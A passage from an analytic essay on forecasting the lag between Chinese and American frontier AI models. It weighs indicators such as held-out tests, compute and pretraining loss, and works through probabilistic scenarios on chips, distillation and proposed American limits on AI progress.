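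Two things would limit the divergence. AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas, so an extra thousand of them may achieve little if they all have to wait for the same chips. Chinese labs can also do research with released American models or their own slightly weaker ones. But the need for chips holds back a lab with fewer of them even more, and American companies are making it harder for Chinese labs to use their models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has already said that the gap may be widening.

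### Regime or restrictions?

American restrictions clearly explain part of the chip shortage. If Chinese companies could buy chips freely, their compute would probably be closer to the American level, as their data centres are. They would still have less money to spend, since China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. It is hard to say how much of this funding gap is due to Party rule. Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software has little obvious connection with it, but the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 probably did make investors more cautious.

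Beijing has also made the shortage worse. In July 2025 Washington again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but the Chinese government then restricted its import. Forecasters who only count American rules would miss this drawback of political control.

The restrictions are partly a response to China's government. Anthropic, for example, justifies them by the danger that authoritarian governments will use AI for surveillance and cyberattacks. But the November rule applies to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, whether or not those countries are autocracies, and the Gulf monarchies have been able to buy large numbers of advanced chips. A democratic China that was as powerful and as much of a rival might face some of the same restrictions.

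Comparisons with other countries also suggest that Party rule is not the main cause of the lag. The Gulf monarchies have had better access to chips than China and are further from the frontier. The French company Mistral faces no American chip embargo and has also trailed DeepSeek. A shortage of compute can roughly account for a six-month lag by itself, which leaves little for censorship or political interference to explain. They may do more harm in ways the lag doesn't measure, such as by keeping people in China from pursuing some ideas.

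The November rule may help separate the two causes, because it cuts China's access to chips while China's political system stays the same. A sharp slowdown in Chinese releases in 2027 would be good evidence that foreign restrictions matter. But American labs are also tightening their defences against distillation, so it would be hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from losing chips and how much from losing American models to learn from.

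## Which indicators should forecasters trust?

Before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, forecasters could find numbers to support almost any view of Chinese AI, but some of those numbers were much better guides than others. China granted far more AI patents than the United States but had far fewer advanced chips. Gul recalls that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek at the time.

### Five tests

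A good indicator is hard to fake. A university can raise its paper count by paying for papers, but a developer can do little to inflate its model's score on questions that weren't in the training data.

Forecasters should look for indicators that someone without a stake in the result can check. Most figures that AI companies publish about themselves don't meet this standard, whether the company is Chinese or American. Government testers such as CAISI meet it only in part, because they work for one of the two rival countries.

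An indicator should measure capability itself or something that helps cause it. More chips let a lab run more experiments, which lead to better models, but an extra patent doesn't improve the model it describes.

An indicator also has to be available early enough to be useful. Citations take years to build up, so the counts available in 2024 mostly reflected work from before ChatGPT. An indicator should also mean the same thing in each country. Patents don't, because the Chinese office grants nearly four times as many as the American one.

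No indicator passes all five tests. Direct measures of capability tend to come late, while early signs such as chip output are several steps removed from a finished model. Forecasts three years ahead therefore have to rely more on chips and talent, and forecasts six months ahead can rely mostly on evaluations of current models.

### An outside check on official figures

Economists faced a similar problem with growth statistics. Governments of all kinds want growth to look high, but in a democracy the opposition or the press may catch them exaggerating. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes an extreme case without such checks, in which Soviet authorities executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because they disliked its findings.

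Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with the light that satellites record at night. Places tend to get brighter as they get richer, and a statistics office can't easily alter what a satellite sees. Martinez used democracies to establish how much reported GDP normally rises when a country gets brighter, then looked at whether it rose by more in autocracies. In simplified form:

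overstatement = (rise in reported GDP per 1% more light in autocracies ÷ the same rise in democracies) − 1

Martinez estimates that the average autocracy overstates its GDP growth by 35%. For example, with invented figures, if reported GDP typically rises by 3% in a democracy when its night lights become 10% brighter, it would rise by 4.05% in an autocracy with the same increase in light. The overstatement applies to the growth rate, so real growth of 4% a year would be reported as 5.4%. After ten years, the official figures would show an economy about 14% larger than it was.

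An early draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistics offices did not explain why autocracies produce less light per dollar of GDP. Any explanation other than exaggeration would also have to account for the draft's finding that the gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as before elections, in years of low growth, and after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid and no longer gained from looking poor.

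In an interview with Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez explained that autocracies avoid inflating figures that others can check, such as international trade. They mostly inflate public investment and government consumption. This is an average across many countries, so it doesn't justify simply cutting China's growth rate by a quarter. But the pattern helps in judging Chinese technology figures. Official research spending resembles government consumption because few outsiders can check it, and Chinese companies have relabelled other costs as research to get tax cuts. A published AI model is more like trade because foreigners can run it.

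### How far should one result move a forecast?

A result has diagnostic value if it is much more likely when a claim is true than when it is false. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

One example is the claim that a new Chinese model is less than six months behind the best American one. The probabilities in the first two rows of this table are invented to show the method.

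| | Top place on a public leaderboard | Strong result on a held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if the claim is true | 60% | 50% |
| Chance if the claim is false | 30% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 10 |
| New probability, starting from 50% | 67% | 91% |
| New probability, starting from 25% | 40% | 77% |

The held-out result is stronger evidence, even though a good model is slightly less likely to achieve it, because a weaker model rarely does.

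A weaker model can top a public leaderboard because there are many leaderboards and many labs, and because developers can train on similar questions. Training text that resembles a test can also raise scores when developers aren't trying to cheat. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compared models trained on different collections of text and found that they scored higher on standard tests when the words in their training text more closely matched those in the tests.

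According to ChinaTechNews, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models carry out programming work by themselves. On Epoch AI's broader index, it scored 152.0 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. An American model had first passed 152 seven months earlier. The coding result was probably genuine, but it was weak evidence of the model's general ability.

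A second leaderboard adds less evidence than the first because leaderboards often use similar questions. Two results that each have a likelihood ratio of 2 would give a combined ratio of 4 only if they were independent.

Tests also become less useful for measuring progress as they age. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test released in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answers can't score much above 93%. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4.1 was 11 points ahead of GPT-4, roughly the gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5. A forecaster who saw only the MMLU scores would have thought progress had nearly stopped.

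Forecasters can estimate probabilities from past cases instead of making them up. For example, they could list every Chinese model that has topped a particular leaderboard and count how many later did well in private tests. With only a few dozen such models, the estimate would be rough, but better than treating each new headline as equally important.

### Pretraining loss

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published a measure that labs had mostly kept secret. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Its loss shows how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and repeats this for every token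 in the test text:

loss = −average of ln(probability given to the correct token)

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 25%, its loss on that token is 1.39. At 50%, the loss is 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

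Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the record covers 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

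Loss is an early indicator because developers know it before they finish the later stages of training. It can also cover models that the public can't use. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model from November, and Anthropic's includes three, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Such figures could replace some of the guesswork about how far unreleased American models are ahead of released ones.

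The main disadvantage of pretraining loss is that it doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards, especially from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives feedback. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. The clearest evidence is his comparison of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

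OpenAI's own record is similar. As thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the same period, its score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153.

It is also unclear how long the fast improvement since February will last. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the improvement is a one-off, and extrapolating the trend into 2028 would repeat the mistake of the textbooks that extrapolated Soviet growth. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the shape of the curve could come from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

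Comparing countries is even harder because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan therefore warns that only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves are comparable, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Outsiders also can't check either curve.

Outsiders can measure the loss of open-weight models, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 on text that none of them could have seen in training, and adjusted for differences in how they split text into tokens. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight scores rose. So roughly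 half of recent progress in these models seems to have come from something other than better pretraining.

This would be a good indicator of the gap if OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own models on Ivanov's text. For now, forecasters can use it to see whether Chinese pretraining is speeding up as OpenAI's did.

Loss could also become less reliable, as Goodhart's law predicts, if governments or labs agree to limit how low it can go. Developers normally want their models to look better than they are, but under a limit they would want them to look worse. Ivanov's example is a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, but it could still be very capable.

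### Ten indicators before DeepSeek's breakthrough

The ranking below is for forecasting how many months the best Chinese model will trail the best American one over the next year or two. It also compares what each indicator suggested in late 2024 with what happened.

| Rank | Indicator | What it suggested in late 2024 | Where it misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders' tests, especially held-out ones | Chinese models were three or four months behind | They cover only released models, so they gave little warning |
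| 2 | Compute and chip output | A lag of more than a year | They understated what DeepSeek could do with few chips |
| 3 | Talent retention | China was keeping more of its best researchers | It gave no date and no clue about which company would succeed |
| 4 | Self-reported benchmarks | DeepSeek-V3 was about level with GPT-4o | They were roughly right about V3, but too generous to V4 Pro in 2026 |
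| 5 | Pretraining loss | Nothing, since the leading American labs kept theirs secret | It would have missed R1's gains from reinforcement learning |
| 6 | Model use | American open models were more popular | Downloads of Chinese models rose mostly after R1 |
| 7 | Adjusted citations | China was well behind | They described research from years earlier |
| 8 | Patents | China had been ahead since about 2020 | They highlighted the wrong companies |
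| 9 | Paper counts | China had been ahead since 2016 | They looked just as good when Chinese models were far behind |
| 10 | Official research spending | Chinese investment was growing fast | Companies had relabelled other costs, and the total hardly reflects AI |

Test results were a good indicator in this comparison. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 129.1 in September 2024, about the same as GPT-4o had scored in May. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 on 26 December, higher than any American model released before OpenAI's first reasoning models came out on 12 September, a lag of three and a half months. A forecaster who assumed a constant lag would have expected a Chinese model to match those reasoning models around the end of December. DeepSeek's R1 arrived three weeks later and scored 139.7, above o1-preview's 135.8 but below the full o1's 142.7.

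This is partly hindsight, because Epoch AI calculated the scores from data available in September 2026. A forecaster in 2024 would have had to piece together a similar picture from separate tests. V3 also came out less than four weeks before R1. The index combines public and private tests, so it is better evidence for outside testing in general than for held-out tests alone.

Compute ranks second, even though it was a poor guide to R1. A rough calculation that converts a tenfold chip shortage into a 20-month lag would have predicted that China would match o1-preview in the spring of 2026. Compute is still useful because chips are hard to fake, outsiders can estimate their number from sales records and satellite images, and a shortage affects models that nobody has started to train. Forecasters can also correct the known error by accounting for distillation and efficient methods, which the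 calculation ignored.

Total compute is a more useful measure than the size of a single training run. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 30,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. Several Chinese companies could probably find that many chips, but they are much less able to supply the compute for the experiments before the run and for serving customers after it.

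Patent totals were a misleading guide to which companies mattered. According to SCCEI, IBM and Microsoft held the most AI patents in nearly every American category. Tencent and Baidu led most Chinese categories, and State Grid, an electricity company, was among the leaders in some. SCCEI does not name OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek among the leading holders. Citations between patents were more useful than the totals because they showed that Chinese inventors relied on American work much more than American inventors relied on Chinese work.

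Self-reported benchmarks rank fairly high among indicators because a company that publishes its weights knows that others will check its results. The usual problem, as with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, is that the company leaves out some tests, but a forecaster can look those up.

R1 also shows why loss belongs in the middle of the table. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same pretrained model, so they had the same pretraining loss. But R1 scored almost seven points higher on Epoch AI's index, and that improvement made DeepSeek famous.

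One surprise is not enough to settle how the indicators should be ranked. Because R1 was good news for China, any indicator that always favours China looks better in this comparison than it should. Forecasters who relied on paper counts would have expected R1, but they would also have expected a Chinese breakthrough every year since 2018. The last three indicators rank low more because they fail the five tests than because of what happened in January 2025.

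### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The order changes if the question is about economic power rather than the best model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through many industries than from inventing it first. In his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late 19th century because it spread machine-making skills widely, even though Germany was better at chemistry.

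Ding argues that people overrate China's technological power because they look at measures of invention, such as research spending and patents. China ranked much lower on measures of how widely businesses use new technology. He calls this gap a "diffusion deficit" and compares it with the Soviet Union's after the Second World War, when impressive science did little for ordinary factories.

For questions about the spread of AI, model use moves from sixth place to first among the indicators. The best evidence would be surveys with the same questions for Chinese and US companies about what they use AI for and whether it saves money. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) describes one that found China strong in applying AI to the physical world, including robots and manufacturing. If other surveys agree, Ding's older evidence may underrate China in this area. The number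 of ordinary engineers who can install and maintain AI systems also matters more for these questions than the number of NeurIPS authors, and pretraining loss matters very little.

Official Chinese figures on AI use deserve the same suspicion as official growth figures. In August 2025 China's State Council set a target of having more than 70% of the country use new AI devices and agents by 2027. This gives local officials a reason to report high numbers, and a factory manager can install a chatbot to please them without changing how the factory works. Electricity use in data centres and payments to cloud companies are harder to inflate, though empty data centres and subsidies can distort both.

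An indicator that normally deserves little trust is sometimes the right one to use. If the question is whether a Chinese model will be first on Arena on 31 December 2027, Arena votes will decide the answer, however poorly they measure difficult work. A forecaster should study how Chinese labs have done on Arena, including how well they tailor models to please its voters, and give much less weight to CAISI's private tests.

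## How can a forecast of who reaches the frontier, and when, be built?

A forecast needs an event described precisely enough that a stranger could decide, on a given day, whether it had happened.

### Questions that a stranger could settle

A good forecasting question specifies a capability, an evaluator, a date and whether unreleased models count. The Manifold prediction market *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* comes close. Traders bet on whether a Chinese model would beat OpenAI's reported o3 score of 25.2% on FrontierMath in 2025, with Epoch AI verifying the result. Near the end of the year, they put the chance at 15%. The rules also required a Chinese organisation to report the score, so a strong model whose developer skipped the test would not have counted.

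Loose wording lets forecasters grade themselves generously. In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard. Its *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* defined success as a lead in broad ability, not in one narrow task. But its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counted the prediction as a hit because Kimi K3 had come first on Arena's WebDev board, which ranks models on building web pages. That is one narrow task, so the prediction missed by the forecasters' own standard.

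Evaluators can also change their methods, as Artificial Analysis did with version 5 of its index, so a forecasting question should name the test version and a backup source.

The answer to a forecasting question can depend on whether an AI system has already been released. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts that ended on 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The forced withdrawal of Fable and Mythos two days after the survey ended did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released them.

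The question should also name China rather than "an authoritarian state", because a country that is now a democracy might become authoritarian and lead in AI without any Chinese lab having caught up. The median expert in the same survey gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progresses quickly, two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

The rest of the forecast uses these three questions, which count only released models.

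| Question | Evaluator | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Has a Chinese model scored 180 on the capabilities index? | Epoch AI | 30 June 2028 |
| Is the best Chinese model less than 12 months behind the best American one? | Epoch AI | 31 December 2030 |
| Has a Chinese model held first place on the index for 30 days in a row? | Epoch AI | 31 December 2030 |

### How earlier forecasts did

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd gave an 83% chance of yes to *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), and the answer was yes in May 2024. China's lag on Epoch AI's index peaked that same month, at 14 months, so the question must have used a fairly generous definition of "frontier". The crowd gave 81% to a similar question on the site, *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?*, and the answer was again yes.

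Forecasters did worse on a question about an exact rank. In October 2024, the crowd gave a Chinese model a 24% chance of reaching the top three on Chatbot Arena within 12 months, and one participant gave it 4%, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024). The question should have resolved yes, because DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index as quoted by Futurism.

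The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Each score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. The three crowd forecasts score 0.03, 0.04 and 0.58, an average of 0.21. Someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge the crowd, but the 0.58 came from underestimating how soon a follower would catch up, the same mistake made with the Soviet bomb.

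*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, has China staying three to six months behind through 2028. So far this looks about right, since the lag in 2026 was roughly six months. The scenario's assumptions about chips and centralization have been less accurate. The project expected China to have 15% of the world's advanced chips and to start gathering most of them into a single national effort in 2026. Epoch AI put the Chinese share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips, and China's labs still compete with one another. The project's argument that methods leak quickly between labs fits the evidence better.

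The State of AI Report's full record is less useful for setting odds because the report doesn't attach probabilities to its predictions. Nobody can therefore check whether its confident predictions came true more often than its tentative ones. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

### How long does China take to match an American model?

China's lag is usually measured backwards, as the age of the American model that the best Chinese model now matches. A forecast needs the forward lag, which is how long China will take to match a newly released American model. Forecasters can measure how long this took for past American models.

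| American model | Score | Released | Chinese model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 | March 2023 | First match in May 2024 | 14 |
| o1-mini | 137 | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | 143 | December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145 | March 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 4 |
| o3 | 147 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.6 or earlier, by April 2026 | 8–12 |
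| GPT-5 | 150 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 or earlier, by April 2026 | 8 at most |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154 | November 2025 | Kimi K3 or earlier, by July 2026 | 8 at most |

The scores come from Epoch AI, except Kimi K3's score of 155.5, which *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated from early results. The waits range from four to 14 months and average between seven and eight, close to Epoch AI's average daily lag of seven months. A simple forecast can assign a 35% chance to a lag of four months, 50% to seven months and 15% to 14 months, which also averages seven months.

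The forecaster then needs to estimate when an American model will reach 180. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, 17.5 points short. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an American model would reach 180 in September 2027. Anthropic's own models have improved by about 25 points a year on scaling01's trend line, so the date could be much earlier. The table below, which also allows for a slowdown to ten points a year, shows when a Chinese model would reach 180.

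| American progress | American date | Lag of 4 months (35%) | Lag of 7 months (50%) | Lag of 14 months (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points a year (25%) | February 2027 | June 2027 | September 2027 | April 2028 |
| 14 points a year (50%) | September 2027 | January 2028 | April 2028 | November 2028 |
| 10 points a year (25%) | March 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | May 2029 |

Multiplying the probabilities and adding up the cases that fall before each deadline gives China a 21% chance of reaching 180 by the end of 2027, 68% by the end of June 2028 and 96% by the end of 2028. The last figure is too confident, because real lags and growth rates could be outside the table's range.

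The pace of American progress affects the Chinese date at least as much as the lag does. Going from the fastest American pace to the slowest delays that date by 13 months, while going from the shortest lag to the longest delays it by ten. Forecasts of American progress can be fairly good over one year. When Epoch AI checked a survey's predictions for 2025, the median prediction was mostly right on tests related to AI research. Errors should be much larger three or four years ahead.

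The table also assumes that the lag does not depend on American speed, which is probably wrong. Kimi K3 was about five months behind by scaling01's estimate, but scaling01's trend line has Chinese models reaching 161, the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, only around 7 March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch. Mythos Preview was well above the earlier American trend, so China has further to go than the five-month lag suggests. If the forecaster moves 20 points of probability from the four-month lag to the 14-month lag in the fastest row, China's chance of reaching 180 by the end of 2027 falls from 21% to 16%.

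### Could a Chinese model take first place?

Adding a lag to the date an American model arrives can never put China ahead, so the possibility of China overtaking needs a separate estimate. American companies built all of the models, about a dozen from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, that had set a record on Epoch AI's index by the end of 2025. American models stayed ahead in 2026, so 16 records is a reasonable guess for the whole period.

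Laplace's rule, applied to those 16 records, gives:

chance that the next record is Chinese = (0 + 1) ÷ (16 + 2) ≈ 6%

The same reasoning gives the chance of at least one Chinese record among the next *m*, after *n* American ones:

chance of at least one = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

At about four records a year, there would be 16 more by the end of 2030, so the chance is 16 ÷ 33, or 48%. Treating each record as an independent 6% chance would give 60%. The formula gives less because each further American record is evidence that the true chance is small.

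Both calculations treat the records as more independent than they are. OpenAI's o1-mini, o1 and o3 all used the same new approach to reasoning, so they are closer to one success than three. The same advantages in chips and money helped American labs set every record. The count also depends on how often companies release models, so a year with many small improvements counts for more than a year with one large one. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months.

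| What counts as one case | Cases so far | Chance that the next is Chinese | Chance of at least one by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record on the index | 16 | 6% | 48% |
| A calendar year | 4 | 17% | 44% |
| A four-year period | 1 | 33% | 33% |

All the figures in the last column are probably too high, because Laplace's rule starts by treating success and failure as equally likely and ignores that China has never been less than four months behind. The historical comparison with South Korea and Taiwan suggested about a 25% chance of taking the lead. Chinese labs have far fewer chips, and the lag has not shrunk steadily towards zero, so 15% seems a reasonable starting point for the chance that China holds first place for 30 days by the end of 2030.

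Extending a trend line doesn't settle who reaches the frontier or when, because the result depends on the index. scaling01's trend lines had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's. Three months after those projections, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, on which the Chinese models fell far behind.

Traders on Polymarket were more sceptical about the short term. In May 2026, they gave a 91.5% chance that no Chinese company would have the top model by 31 December. American labs held all top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index in early December, so the traders were probably right.

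### Five events that would change the forecast

A forecaster can now estimate how particular events would change the forecast. For each event, the table gives the chance that it happens by the end of 2030, then the chances of staying within 12 months and of taking first place, both if it happens and if it doesn't. These are illustrative judgements, chosen so that each row averages out to 75% for staying within 12 months, which is the starting point from the historical record, and 15% for taking first place.

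| Event | Chance | Within 12 months: if it happens / if not | First place: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gets far more advanced chips | 25% | 88% / 71% | 27% / 11% |
| American labs stop most distillation | 40% | 69% / 79% | 12% / 17% |
| AI does most AI research | 50% | 65% / 85% | 10% / 20% |
| A crackdown in Beijing hits the leading labs | 15% | 45% / 80% | 7% / 16% |
| The US slows its labs and China does not follow | 20% | 91% / 71% | 35% / 10% |

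A crackdown in Beijing has the largest effect on the forecast for staying close, at 35 points, and an American slowdown has the largest effect on the forecast for first place, at 25 points. Other forecasters would choose different numbers, but they can use the table to see which ones they disagree about.

eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project expects the American lead to shrink to nearly nothing by 2030 if Washington enforces its chip rules badly, and to last until 2035 or beyond if it enforces them well. China could also make more of its own chips, but forecasters have tended to expect this too soon. In late 2024, Metaculus forecasters answering *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained*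 (2024) gave a 71% chance that China would train a frontier model mainly on Chinese chips before 2027, provided it had a frontier model at all. DeepSeek's failed attempt on Huawei chips makes that forecast look optimistic, though the outcome may depend on whether models such as Meituan's count.

Distillation helps China stay close to the frontier much more than it helps China lead, because a student model rarely surpasses its teacher. A participant in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* said that distillation "keeps you behind". Stopping it would therefore lower China's odds of staying within 12 months of the frontier more than its odds of taking first place.

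**AI-driven research.** If AI speeds up American research by 50% and Chinese research by 20%, a six-month lag hardly changes in the first year, but the effect builds up:

lag after *t* months = (6 + 0.3*t*) ÷ 1.5

After four years the lag is 13.6 months, past the 12-month limit. More researchers would probably help China little. The AI Futures Project estimated that even a thousandfold increase in research talent would make progress only 25 times faster, because of the shortage of chips.

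A sudden change of policy under Xi, like the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, is a greater political danger to the labs than a change of leader. Forecasters are often right to expect continuity at the top. Before the 2022 Party congress, according to CSET, bettors gave Xi a 94% chance of staying on as leader and a forecasting crowd gave him 87%, and he stayed. Beijing now depends on the labs more than it did during the crackdown, so the table lists only a 15% chance of another one.

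### What would American limits do?

In 2026 the heads of the leading American labs began to propose limits on their own progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

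Amodei's waiting period would have a modest effect. If a lab needs six months to build each generation of models and could do nothing useful during a 60-day wait, each generation would take eight months, and the lab would work at 75% of its old speed. A 90-day wait would reduce that to 67%. In practice, labs would keep working with their older models, so these are the largest slowdowns the rule could cause.

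The time China would need to catch up is:

months to catch up = lag ÷ (Chinese speed − American speed)

If China starts six months behind and its labs keep their current speed, it would catch up after 24 months under the shorter wait and 18 under the longer one. But Chinese labs learn from American models, so they would probably slow down too. At 90% of their old speed, they would catch up after 40 months under the shorter wait and about 26 under the longer one.

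Altman and Brockman's limits could let China catch up much sooner. A lab that reached a limit would stop there until it could show its safeguards were good enough. A Chinese lab six months behind and not covered by the agreement could reach the same level six months later and keep going. If Chinese labs accepted the same limits, both countries might stay at the same level for a while. That would do little to raise China's chance of taking first place, since a tie doesn't count.

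Limits on releases would change the rankings even if they didn't affect research. If American labs had to hold back every model for six months and Chinese labs did not, the two countries' released models would be about equal. Something like this happened briefly in June 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 drew praise for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working independently while the US government was still debating how to release Fable and Mythos. scaling01 suspects that legal uncertainty also led American labs to hold back stronger models in July, making Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

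The median expert gave a 50% probability that a government would restrict some release by 2030. A restriction that slowed American labs for many months but left Chinese labs alone is much less likely, which is why it is 20% in the table. Opponents would also argue that such a law hands the lead to China, which would make it harder to pass without Chinese participation.

### When to change the forecast

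A forecaster should update the forecast when one of the five events happens or becomes much more likely. If Congress passed limits that bound only American labs, the chance of a Chinese model taking first place would rise from 15% to 35%. If the Commerce Department refused nearly all licences under its November chip rule, and Huawei's output stayed low, the chance would fall towards 11%. Updating on several changes at once takes more care, because the events affect one another. For example, a government that restrained its own labs might also tighten chip exports so that China could not take advantage.

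Two dates in 2027 are worth marking in advance. Data centres that serve Chinese companies need licences by mid-February. scaling01's range for when a Chinese model will score 161 ends on 18 June, and reaching that score later would suggest that the lag is growing.

The forecast for China should also fall with each year that no Chinese model takes first place, because that year adds evidence for American leadership and leaves China less time to overtake. Counting by calendar years, Laplace's rule gives China a 44% chance at the end of 2026, 33% at the end of 2027, 22% at the end of 2028 and 11% at the end of 2029. A forecast that starts at 15% and declines in the same proportion would fall to about 11%, 7% and 4% over those three years.

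Headlines about China "closing the gap" usually don't justify changing a forecast. ABC News ran one in mid-September 2026, when Kimi K3 had already dropped from third place to ninth. In October, InternetUA's *Китай може обійти США в розвитку штучного інтелекту до 2030 року* (2026) said that China could overtake the United States in AI by 2030. But Bloomberg Intelligence, whose forecast it described, expected American companies to keep the most powerful models and China to win on cost.

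Results a company chooses to publish at launch also deserve little weight. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests the company reported, and beat Fable 5 on 12. None of the tests covered hacking or very long documents, and they included little serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.
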